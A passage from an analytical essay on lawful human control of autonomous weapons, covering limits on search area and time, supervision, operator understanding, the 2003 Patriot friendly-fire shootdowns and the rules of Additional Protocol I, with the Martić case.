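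The three measures are equivalent in the formula, but in practice they depend on different conditions. A boundary works without a radio link if the weapon can determine its own position. Barriers need soldiers who control the ground, which rules them out for most attacks deep in enemy territory. A supervisor cannot intervene if the enemy has jammed her link to the weapon. Even with a working link, she may accept a wrong target because the machine has proposed it, a tendency known as automation bias. The ICRC warned in 2019 that, for this reason among others, supervision is no panacea.

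The value of s can also change during a mission. A supervisor who catches nine wrong attacks in ten with one weapon may catch very few when twenty weapons attack within the same minute. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, by an ICRC legal adviser, suggests that designers may need to make autonomous systems work at human speed so that people can control them. A ship's missile defence has only seconds to respond, so slowing it down would defeat its purpose, and the crew has to rely on a low λ and a small area instead.

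Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone will be enough in most modern fighting. A target that is military by nature, such as a warship, will probably keep that status during the attack. But a bridge is a lawful target only in some circumstances, so a target profile that identifies bridges perfectly is not enough to determine whether the weapon should attack one. They think human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable situations.

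Some of these measures have entered the negotiations in Geneva. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the measures in the expert group's draft included limiting operation to a defined perimeter and restricting use to military objects. A perimeter caps A, but a cap of 10,000 square kilometres would fit that description as well as a cap of 10.

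### Are the limits loosening?

Early autonomous weapons had some of these limits built in. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from a Dutch peace organisation, says that air defence guns such as the Goalkeeper and the Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer systems. One reason it gives is that their static position automatically restricts the area in which they operate. (A ship moves, of course, but its gun covers only the water around it.)

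A mobile weapon does not have that restriction. For example, a gun that covers everything within 2 kilometres for ten minutes covers about 2 square-kilometre-hours, while a loitering munition that searches 300 square kilometres for three hours covers 900. If wrong targets were equally common in both places, the munition would encounter more than 400 times as many. In practice the difference could be larger, because there are usually more civilian objects on land than in the path of an incoming missile.

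In March 2026 the ICRC described "recent trends towards loosening the constraints on where, and against what" forces may use autonomous weapons. Its descriptions of practice have changed a little since 2019, when it wrote that the vast majority of systems were constrained in space and not mobile. It now writes that many are fixed in place. In both reports it wrote that a human supervises almost all systems in real time, although in the 2026 summary it wrote only "often".

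These differences in wording are weak evidence, because the ICRC published no counts for either year and wants states to adopt a treaty quickly. The works it cites for the recent trends date from 2021 to 2025, so they cannot show what changed in 2026. The ICRC still says that autonomous weapons are currently used against objects and not people, with mines as the exception. On its account, then, the limit on attacking people has mostly held, while forces are developing weapons for a wider range of objects and situations.

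Narang broadly agrees, but from a very different point of view. He wants India to develop military drones quickly, and he observes that drones are gradually becoming more autonomous in Ukraine and in the fighting between Israel, Iran and armed groups in Gaza. But his scale runs from fully manual drones to ones that plan and carry out their own missions, so a drone can move up it just by navigating without a pilot, while a human still picks the target.

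Many loitering munitions are in this intermediate position. Bode and Watts's *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* found that most existing ones have a human operator who authorises strikes on targets the system has designated. If someone really checks each target, s may be high. But because the software already designates targets, a force could remove the approval step without building a new aircraft. An outside observer who examined the wreckage might not be able to tell whether a human had approved the strike.

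Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that development is moving towards mobile weapons and more kinds of target, and that more autonomous functions are appearing in drones used in war. Neither the ICRC nor Narang gives figures for how large an area these weapons search, how long they stay active or how often they attack without approval. Without those figures, no one can calculate how much civilians' exposure has grown.

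### Don't all weapons have uncertain effects?

If uncertainty about effects is a reason to limit autonomous weapons, it might seem to be a reason to limit every weapon. A gunner does not know exactly where a shell will land, and a pilot who bombs a bridge does not know who will drive onto it while the bomb is falling.

Specialists disagree about whether autonomous weapons are inherently more hazardous than existing ones, a question raised in IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that they carry a qualitatively different degree of risk from semi-autonomous weapons. The ICRC leaves the question open, writing that autonomous weapons create legal difficulties that other weapons do not create, or do not create "to the same degree".

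The failures of autonomous weapons differ from those of other complex weapons mostly in degree. In a UNIDIR press release, Holland Michel grants that all complex weapons fail, but considers autonomous systems unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This is too strong as a general rule, because some of their failures are foreseeable, such as a radar recogniser's errors at angles missing from its training data. The same recogniser would make the same errors in a weapon that waits for human approval, but there a person might catch them.

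Autonomous weapons differ in kind from artillery in how they come to strike a particular place. A gunner chooses an aim point. The shell may miss, but it will probably land near that point, so she can find out what is there and hold her fire if it is a school. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a description of a target, and the weapon strikes wherever something fits it. If refugees in lorries that fit the description take a different road, the weapon could strike them there, while a shell aimed at the old road would miss them.

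Even this difference has borderline cases. A missile that locks on to a target after launch may pick a different aircraft from the one the pilot intended. Soldiers who bombard a whole grid square may not know who is inside it, although they know where and when the shells will fall. An autonomous weapon that searches a tiny area for a few seconds can be more predictable than an artillery barrage. As the search area (A) and search time (T) shrink, leaving the choice of target to the weapon matters less in practice. A commander therefore cannot judge how much danger a weapon poses just from the way it selects targets.

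The comparison with an infantry patrol is harder for critics of autonomous weapons to answer. An officer who sends out a patrol cannot say whom it will shoot, where or when, and soldiers can be much less predictable than machines. A requirement to foresee each individual target would rule out patrols too. But a soldier who sees that a lorry is full of children can decide not to fire, even if nobody foresaw that they would be there. An unsupervised autonomous weapon can hold its fire only for reasons that its designers or training data have put into the software. Its user has to foresee more before using it because nobody will be there to reassess the target.

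## Understandability: what the operator can know about the weapon

A user who has to judge possible strikes before launch can use only what she knows about the weapon at that moment. Understandability depends on both the system and the person, so two officers with identical munitions may know very different amounts about them.

### What understanding depends on

Holland Michel names expertise, workload, the interface, experience and trust among the factors that affect how well a person understands a system.

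How people interpret the same information depends on their expertise. If a screen shows a target with a score of 0.9, an operator may assume that the weapon is right nine times in ten. But a machine learning engineer knows that a network can give a score of 0.9 to something unlike anything in its training data.

Workload affects how much time operators have to think about what a weapon is doing. An operator with one drone can ask why it turned north, but with twelve she may notice only that they are all still flying. Too little work is also a problem. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working on air defence systems, mainly the American Patriot. He quotes a general who described a missile crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that nearly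 always works, and slow to take over when it doesn't.

The interface limits what the operator sees. According to MIT Technology Review, the Patriot's control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons. An operator who sees only a missile icon cannot tell a clear case from a marginal one. More evidence on the screen would help only if the operator had the time and training to use it. In a study of human–machine interfaces, UNIDIR (2022) considers screen design together with operators' training and mental workload.

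People learn from experience where a system goes wrong, provided they find out about its errors. A crew that fires at real targets once in a decade learns little this way. Automation can also erode operators' existing skills, because they no longer practise the task by hand.

Unlike the other items on the list, trust is an attitude rather than a kind of knowledge, but it affects whether operators look for errors. Operators who trust a system too much don't check it, and those who trust it too little may keep it from acting during a mass missile attack, when only the machine can respond fast enough.

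### Mechanism, limits and reasons

Understanding a weapon can mean knowing its mechanism, the limits within which it works, or the reason for a particular output. An anti-radar seeker, for example, works by comparing incoming signals with a stored signature. Its limits include areas where civilian radars use similar frequencies, or where hillsides reflect a signal so that it seems to come from somewhere else. If the weapon turned away from a radar, the reason might be that the radar had stopped transmitting.

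A person can know one of these without the others. The engineer who designed the comparison may not know which radars the airports in a war zone use. A veteran operator may know that the weapon performs badly near hills but not why. An investigator with the weapon's log may be able to tell why it dived at 14:05 but not what it would have done at 14:10.

An operator deciding whether to launch mostly needs to know the weapon's limits. An investigator needs to know why the weapon acted as it did, and whoever repairs a fault needs to know the mechanism behind it. Article 36 asks what level of understandability people need to use a system with sufficient control, and the answer may therefore differ for each of them.

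Interpretability means being able to follow a system's workings directly. Explainability concerns the reasons for its outputs, which often come from a second program that analyses the system. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024) quotes a definition of explainable AI research that includes the goal of making systems "understandable to human stakeholders". However, a tired lieutenant may not understand the system even when a correct explanation is available.

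### Testing what people understand

Asking operators whether they understand a weapon mainly measures their confidence. It is better to give them something to do.

One test of understandability is to show people an input and ask them to forecast the output. If a person guesses gᵢ in case i and the system produces mᵢ, the person's average error over n cases is (1/n) × Σ|gᵢ − mᵢ|. Researchers call the ability to make such forecasts simulatability.

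Testers can also show people a mixture of right and wrong outputs and ask them to find the errors. Suppose a recogniser labels 100 vehicles and gets 10 wrong. An operator who rejects every label catches all 10 errors but also rejects the 90 correct labels. If she accepts every label, she is right 90% of the time without having understood anything. Testers therefore need to measure both the share of wrong labels she rejects and the share of correct labels she rejects. An operator who rejects 8 of the 10 wrong labels and 9 of the 90 correct ones scores 80% on the first measure and 10% on the second.

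A third method is to ask people in advance when they would rely on the system. If an operator says she would use the recogniser in clear weather but not in fog, testers can check whether its errors occur in fog. This method comes closest to the decision a commander has to make before launch.

People can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can measure interpretability directly. Researchers can only change things that might affect it, such as the number of inputs, and measure what people can then do.

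Their preregistered experiments, with 3,800 participants, used software that predicted the prices of New York apartments. Some participants had a model with two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others had one with eight. Some could see the formula, while for others the model was a black box. The models made nearly the same predictions, so differences in the results came from how the researchers presented the models. Participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

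Participants who saw the two-input formula were best at forecasting the model's output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than the others did. The researchers also included unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. Participants who could see the formula were worse at correcting these mistakes, perhaps because the extra information overloaded them.

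Anyone who knows that the formula adds a large sum for each bathroom can predict that it will give that apartment a high price. To realise that the price is wrong, they also have to notice that the apartment is unusual and have some idea what it would sell for, and the formula contains neither fact.

The participants were members of the public judging property prices, in no danger, and the model was a simple formula, so the experiments cannot show how a trained missile crew would perform with a neural network. The results still undermine the assumption that showing people how a model works will help them catch its mistakes.

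The same problem arises with explanations of single outputs. A recent study of this problem, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), is a "human-centered audit" of benchmarks for Shapley values in high-stakes settings. Lloyd Shapley published the underlying method in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. Applied to software, it divides an output among the inputs.

For example, a recogniser might give a vehicle a "tank" score of 0.2 with neither heat nor shape data, 0.5 with heat alone, 0.4 with shape alone and 0.9 with both. Adding heat data raises the score by 0.3 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes after shape, so the Shapley value for heat is the average, 0.4. The value for shape is the average of 0.2 and 0.4, or 0.3. The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

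The arithmetic is exact, and an operator could learn from it that heat mattered more than shape. But a tractor with a hot engine would get the same values as a tank if it produced the same scores. A benchmark that checks only whether the values are correct would not measure whether they help the operator tell a tank from a tractor.

### Does understanding make a weapon predictable?

People who understand a weapon can often predict what it will do. But even complete knowledge of the mechanism is not enough to predict who will step on a mine or which direction Vicsek's simulated particles will take as a group.

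People can also predict systems they do not understand. The handler of an explosives dog does not know how its brain turns a smell into a signal, but after years with the dog she may know that it is excellent in the morning, worse in the heat and useless near food. Statistical testing works similarly, because testers can count failures without knowing the mechanism.

Knowledge gained from experience covers only conditions similar to those already tried. If smugglers start to wrap explosives in a new plastic, a dog handler's experience may no longer apply, but a chemist who knew which vapours pass through the plastic could predict whether the dog would still detect the explosives. Understanding is therefore most valuable in unfamiliar conditions, which are common in war. An opaque system with a long record might be acceptable for a task that hardly changes, but its record is less reassuring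 once the enemy adapts.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot has a radar, launchers and a control station with a small crew. Its computer classifies each object the radar tracks by its flight path and other characteristics, using criteria that engineers programmed. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under human supervision.

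According to Hawley, the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early 1970s system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where misidentification was much less likely. When the US Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews against using the automatic mode. Crews used it during the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. The mode's apparent success made the Army confident in it.

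During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot was assigned to stop tactical ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted up to 40 American Patriot fire units and 22 from four other countries.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got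 no reply. They fired, and the interceptor killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery's own position. The command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

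In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The battery had targeted the aircraft, according to Boese in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The U.S. Army (2004) reported no casualties.

The Patriots also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American units. Nine were against missiles, and the other two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft and killed three people.

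### What the inquiries found

The RAF's board of inquiry listed the programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile among several factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the aircraft met them as it began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

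The Tornado's IFF equipment had also failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The crew had checked the switches and did not know anything was wrong. The battery could also have used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring unit and had a poor picture of the airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software was selecting targets.

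The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on false alarms. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. A crew who knew that a classification could change within seconds would have had a reason to wait.

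US Central Command put more weight on the aircraft's failed transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Both accounts can be correct, but the RAF board's is more useful for preventing another accident, because transponders will sometimes fail.

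In the F/A-18 case, Central Command found that each report of a missile made the operators at the other sites more confident. If both batteries used the same classification software, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The published summary does not explain why anyone mistook a jet for a much faster missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, but the summary gives no details.

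The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls across the incidents. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence units did not share enough information to form a common picture. The Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but this war involved nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights.

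An Army briefing also identified training as a problem. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes the briefing as saying that control officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills for following other air traffic had "atrophied". The Army's full inquiry was classified, but Hawley's 2007 report quotes the inquiry's criticism of "rote drills" that replaced high-level judgement.

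### What later writers inferred

Hawley led a study for the Army on why the crews had behaved as they did and concluded that the shootdowns were almost inevitable. Repeated tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft and missiles, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not reflect the test results. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors and never tested that assumption.

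Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had a reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation. But the Defense Science Board's task force also criticised how crews were trained to trust the software, and it finished in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team first reported its results. This makes his explanation more credible, although "almost inevitable" is hard to establish from two accidents.

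His 2017 account of the F/A-18 shootdown differs from the official one. He wrote that radar interference had produced a false track where there was no missile. After the Tornado incident, commanders had put launchers on standby so they could check again before firing. The tactical director at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the launchers should be prepared. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then detected the jet while searching for a missile.

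Central Command's summary, by contrast, says that the operators misidentified the aircraft and that a command centre ordered the launch. Hawley's own 2007 report also says that the jet was misclassified as a ballistic missile. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the classified evidence. If the official version is right, the operators were wrong about what was in the sky, whereas Hawley's later version implies that the director did not know, or forgot under pressure, what his order would make the weapon do.

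The sources also disagree about how much time was available for the Tornado decision. Hawley gives less than 10 seconds, while the RAF board gives about a minute. A trained operator might question a classification if given a minute, but is unlikely to in 10 seconds.

*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for earlier causes, using the shootdowns as one of four cases in a theory that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. This is compatible with Hawley's account, but it is an interpretation of the accidents, and the inquiries did not establish it.

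### How the Patriot measures up

The Patriot succeeded in all nine of its attempts against ballistic missiles, but a sample that small is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%. Both shootdowns of friendly aircraft count as failures if the system's specified function includes sparing them. If the specification is only the programmed criteria, the Tornado shootdown does not count as a failure, because the aircraft met those criteria.

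The failure rate depends on the denominator. Two mistakes in 11 engagements is 18%, but two in 41,000 friendly flights is about one in 20,000. Even at that low rate, a campaign of 41,000 flights would have only about a 13% chance of passing without a shootdown, if the risk to each flight was independent. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2% of engagements. A missile symbol was therefore much more likely to be wrong in a sky full of friendly aircraft than in the mass attack the crews had trained for.

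The failures in Iraq were technically more predictable than the crews' surprise suggests. Misclassifications and IFF failures had both appeared in tests or exercises before the war, and both happened again in Iraq. People who knew the test results therefore had grounds to expect this kind of failure, although the public record lacks the error rates needed for an exact comparison.

Operational predictability was low for the crews. They did not foresee that a descending Tornado would match the criteria for a missile. According to Hawley's later account, the tactical director did not foresee that launchers would fire as soon as he made them ready. An engineer with the criteria and the aircraft's flight path could have predicted the Tornado's classification, but the crew had neither the aircraft's identity nor a good picture of the airspace.

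Predictability of effects was also low, because nobody could say in advance where a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would cross a battery's field of fire. Better planning could have made this easier to foresee. The RAF board noted that the return route might have been different if planners had considered the batteries' positions.

How well people understood the system depended on their role. Engineers had written the classification criteria and could inspect them, so the system was not a black box in the machine learning sense. The crews could operate the controls and carry out their drills, but their training had not prepared them for the system's known errors. Teaching them how radar works would not have helped much, because they mainly lacked knowledge of the system's limits.

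The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. The Army made some of these changes and began to teach operators how to question the system's classifications. But in a 2006 test of new software, Hawley's team saw friendly-fire incidents similar to those in Iraq, and the Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the software than they were getting. Hawley wrote in 2017 that such incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

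## What legal responsibility requires

An army that trains its operators badly may lose friendly aircraft, but it does not necessarily break the law, because international humanitarian law mostly protects civilians and people who can no longer fight. The rules that matter most for autonomous weapons are in Articles 36, 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. None of these articles contains the words "predictable", "reliable" or "understandable", so lawyers have to infer which of these properties each rule depends on.

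### Article 36: approving a new weapon

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The 2021 SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac) notes that lawyers disagree about whether this duty binds states that have not joined the treaty, and that relatively few states were known to conduct reviews regularly.

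The reviewer judges the weapon in its normal or expected use, not in a particular attack. She should reject it if soldiers could not direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as IHL requires. Much of her evidence comes from tests, so she depends on the weapon's reliability and technical predictability. A 1% failure rate in tests would mislead her if the rate in war turned out to be 10%.

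The ICRC argues that she also needs a weapon she can understand and explain, because otherwise she could not anticipate how it will operate. The ICRC also says a state must review a weapon again if a change in its functioning affects how it selects or attacks targets. A weapon that keeps learning after activation could therefore need a new review in the middle of a mission, when nobody at headquarters may know that it has changed.

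In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, describes how demanding the tests would be. Testers would have to reproduce the kinds of data the system will receive and the tasks it will perform. They would also need a complete list of what could make it go wrong, from bias to enemy hacking. No tester can guarantee that such a list is complete. They would also have to check that the system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed. Boothby also thinks commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, within any limits set by the review. A commander's legal position may therefore depend on testing and review that other people did years earlier.

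States disagree about how much the review should cover. Some, including the United States, leave the rules on conducting attacks largely to the user, since soldiers can use most weapons lawfully or unlawfully. The Netherlands considers those rules relevant to the review. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac favour the wider approach for autonomous weapons, because designers have already made some of the choices a soldier would otherwise make during the attack.

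### Article 51: limiting the effects of an attack

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one, and attacks with a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as IHL requires. Article 51(5)(b) contains the proportionality rule, which requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

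These rules depend mainly on the predictability of a weapon's effects. The ICRC gives the example of a commander who activates a weapon against troop carriers in an area where she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. That would be an indiscriminate attack even if the weapon worked perfectly. In the ICRC's view, it would also be indiscriminate to activate the weapon without knowing whether anything other than military vehicles could trigger it, so ignorance of the possible effects would not excuse her.

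Reliability matters too, because a user has to expect malfunctions among the weapon's effects. If the weapon attacks the nearest source of radio signals at the end of one flight in five, she has to include those attacks in her assessment.

Whether the commander who launched the anti-radar weapon broke the law depends on what she could reasonably have foreseen when she launched it. The outcome alone, whether a strike beside a clinic or a lucky miss, does not show whether she obeyed the law. If the clinic was on her map and the enemy often placed radars near buildings, she could have foreseen a strike beside it without knowing that it would happen.

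Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. On one interpretation, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues argue instead that it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon directly endangers anything in the area that fits its target profile. The ICRC agrees, and adds that people have to make the legal assessments and cannot make them after activation if the weapon then operates without human intervention. If the attack begins at activation, the user needs much more foresight, because she has to assess strikes that may happen hours later.

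It also affects how she weighs the military advantage. Several states assess the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than part by part. The ICRC accepts this for loitering weapons that attack radars as part of one operation against an enemy's air defences, where destroying each radar contributes to the same result. If the strikes have no such connection, she must be able to justify each one separately. She therefore needs to foresee both which radars the weapon might destroy and what their loss would contribute.

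### Article 57: precautions

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives, and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. If they learn that a target is not a military objective, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm, they must cancel or suspend the attack. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

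Compliance with Article 57 depends more than compliance with Article 51 on what a user can find out and still change. The ICRC argues that nobody can excuse a missed precaution on the grounds that an autonomous weapon made it impossible. If a commander could feasibly use another weapon that would allow her to warn civilians or stop the strike, Article 57 may require her to use it. A built-in safeguard, such as a timer that deactivates the weapon, does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

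Article 57 gives understandability some legal weight, even though it does not mention it. Suppose an army has two loitering munitions with the same range, warhead and test results. One shows its supervisor what it has detected in time for her to cancel the attack, while the other shows only that it is about to strike. If both are available and the enemy is not jamming the link, she would probably find it hard to justify choosing the second for a mission near civilians. If only the second is available, Article 57 does not automatically prohibit it, but she will have to rely more on limits to its area, time and targets.

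### What "reasonable certainty" adds

Boulanin and colleagues derive from these articles the standard that a user must be reasonably certain about a weapon's effects and able to limit them, though none of the articles states it. The rules on indiscriminate attacks, proportionality and precautions all require people to limit what their weapons do. People can do this, and so comply with the rules, only if they can reasonably foresee how a weapon will function in the circumstances and what effects will follow.

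The argument is convincing about a weapon's effects but less so about its functioning, because people can sometimes limit the effects without being able to predict how the weapon will behave. In the earlier example of a drone swarm attacking a lone warship in an empty sea, the navy can be reasonably certain that the swarm will hit only the warship without knowing which drone will attack first or how the image recogniser distinguishes a ship from a wave. Understanding the weapon is not always enough either, as the mine shows.

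Understanding a weapon is therefore a means to reasonable certainty, and in some places users can manage without understanding it. They usually need to understand it in a town, because they may meet conditions that nobody tested and need some idea of what might make the weapon fail there.

The ICRC makes this point with precision-guided munitions, which are not autonomous weapons under its definition. A user has to know whether a munition relies on GPS or a laser, because an enemy can mislead GPS guidance with false signals and block a laser with smoke. The analogy is good, but it supports a fairly modest requirement. The pilot needs to know what will defeat the guidance system, but not how the receiver calculates its position. For an autonomous weapon, the equivalent would be knowing that its recognition system performs badly at dusk, or that it has not been trained or tested on the local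 make of ambulance.

The ICRC goes further and argues that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, because using it amounts to "blind firing". This is persuasive if the user cannot predict the output, but the conclusion does not follow if she can predict it from long experience in similar conditions and is only unable to explain it.

Explanation also helps investigators establish who was responsible for a violation. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac argue that respect for IHL requires people to be able to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to the individuals involved, and without this investigators could not assign responsibility. The user of an opaque weapon might foresee its effects well enough, but an investigator might still be unable to tell a bad order from a software fault. Recording the weapon's sensor data, communications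 and onboard decisions would help, even if nobody could fully explain the software.

Boulanin and colleagues do not say what probability would count as reasonable certainty. In the invented radar missions described earlier, the chance of at least one wrong attack was 33% over a large area and 1% over a small one. No single threshold could separate lawful missions from unlawful ones, because a 1% chance of hitting a hospital is much more serious than the same chance of hitting an empty van. The lawyer also needs to know what advantage the commander expects and whether the commander has a safer option.

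### The rockets fired at Zagreb

One of the clearest cases about a weapon's foreseeable effects involves a weapon without autonomy. On 2 and 3 May 1995, forces of the Republic of Serb Krajina, a breakaway Serb territory in Croatia, fired Orkan rockets carrying cluster munitions at Zagreb. The attacks killed seven people and wounded more than 200, according to the Institute for War & Peace Reporting's *Serb Rebel Leader in Croatia Gets 35 Years*. Quimbee's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić*, a case brief for law students, puts the area of destruction at two hectares.

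On 12 June 2007, the trial chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) found Milan Martić, the territory's president, guilty of ordering the attacks (*Prosecutor v. Milan Martić*, 2007). The chamber established that the rockets had indiscriminately struck densely populated areas in the city centre and around the airport, according to tportal's *Ruling in Perisic case second ICTY verdict for artillery attacks on Zagreb* (2011). His 35-year sentence, which also covered many other crimes, became final in 2008.

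The finding did not depend on a malfunction, and more reliable bomblets would have made the attack worse. The Orkan is designed to spread its bomblets over two hectares, and in a crowded city an area that size will contain many people who are not military targets.

According to Quimbee's summary, Martić claimed that he had aimed only at military targets and had not known what the bombs could do to civilians. His defence therefore concerned his intention and foresight, and did not depend on a malfunction. His claim of ignorance was especially weak for the 3 May attack, because he ordered it after the first attack had already hit the city. He could know how widely the bomblets would land without knowing how the rocket released them.

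According to the online encyclopedia article *Trial of Milan Martić*, the Martić judgment and those in two other cases established that an indiscriminate or disproportionate attack can count as the crime of attacking civilians. A prosecutor can therefore cite the choice of a weapon unsuited to a populated area as evidence against the person who ordered the attack.

The precedent is less helpful for autonomous weapons. The Orkan's spread is roughly the same wherever it lands, so a commander can look it up and compare it with a map. The equivalent figure for a loitering munition that searches for lorries depends on how many civilian lorries are in the area that day, so no manual can provide it. Martić's case shows how a court can treat effects that were known or obvious, but it gives little guidance on effects that a careful commander tried to foresee and misjudged.

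### Can an unexplained output support a lawful attack?

Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that commanders need explanations to apply all three of the main rules. They must judge honestly, from the facts available, whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, and they cannot do so if software labels the person a fighter and nobody knows why. If the software has also weighed civilian harm against military advantage, they need an explanation to know how it did so. They can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led the software to select it.

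Sullivan accepts that such systems may generally identify targets more accurately than people, but he objects that their users could not assess the results by standards written for human judgement. His argument is strong for software that recommends a target to a commander, who can ask for reasons before deciding.

An autonomous weapon raises a different problem, because the user decides whether to activate it before there is any output to explain. If she activates it at one o'clock and it selects a lorry at two, even a perfect explanation of that selection comes too late to inform her decision, though a supervisor with a working link might still use it to cancel the strike. Before activating the weapon, she needs to know what it will respond to and what is likely to be in the area. She might learn this from explanations of earlier outputs, but she could also learn it from a well-designed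 series of tests.

The opposing view is based on the wording of the law. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac write that some states and experts regard IHL as concerned only with effects, so that armed forces may use any combination of people and machines as long as the expected or actual effects are lawful. They cite submissions from Israel, Russia and the United States for the view that avoiding unlawful effects matters more than whether a person or a machine applies the rules. Russia has argued that autonomous weapons could reduce unintended attacks on civilians by removing operators' mistakes.

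One could go further and argue that the law has never required anyone to know how a weapon works. Soldiers have always used fuses, explosives and guidance systems they could not explain. Articles 51 and 57 refer to effects, expected harm and feasible precautions, not to a weapon's inner workings. If a commander has good evidence that an opaque weapon will strike only military radars in a given area, the text gives no obvious reason to prohibit the attack.

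It is difficult to decide what counts as good evidence. Boothby asks whether acceptable performance in tests is enough when nobody knows how the system turns inputs into outputs. The system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic could later produce a disastrous error. There may be no engineer who understands how a learned recogniser works, whereas an engineer somewhere understands a conventional fuse even if the soldiers using it may not.

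Boothby mostly leaves his questions open, but he expects states to require different levels of trustworthiness for different uses. He suggests that, on a scale of zero to ten, a decision to use nuclear weapons might require a ten, and other uses of force a high or very high score. He recognises that people also make mistakes, but argues that others can identify and learn from those mistakes, which may be impossible with an opaque system. He also expects a state fighting for survival to pursue a useful technology vigorously, even if some interpretations of the law would prohibit it. That prediction is probably sound, but it does not show that the weapon would be lawful.

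The effects-based view fits the wording of the articles better. Even under this view, an expectation based only on test results is reasonable only where conditions resemble the tests, so an opaque weapon has fewer lawful uses than one whose limits people understand. For example, it might be acceptable against warships in waters that its testers know well, but not in a harbour full of ferries.

### Individual criminal responsibility
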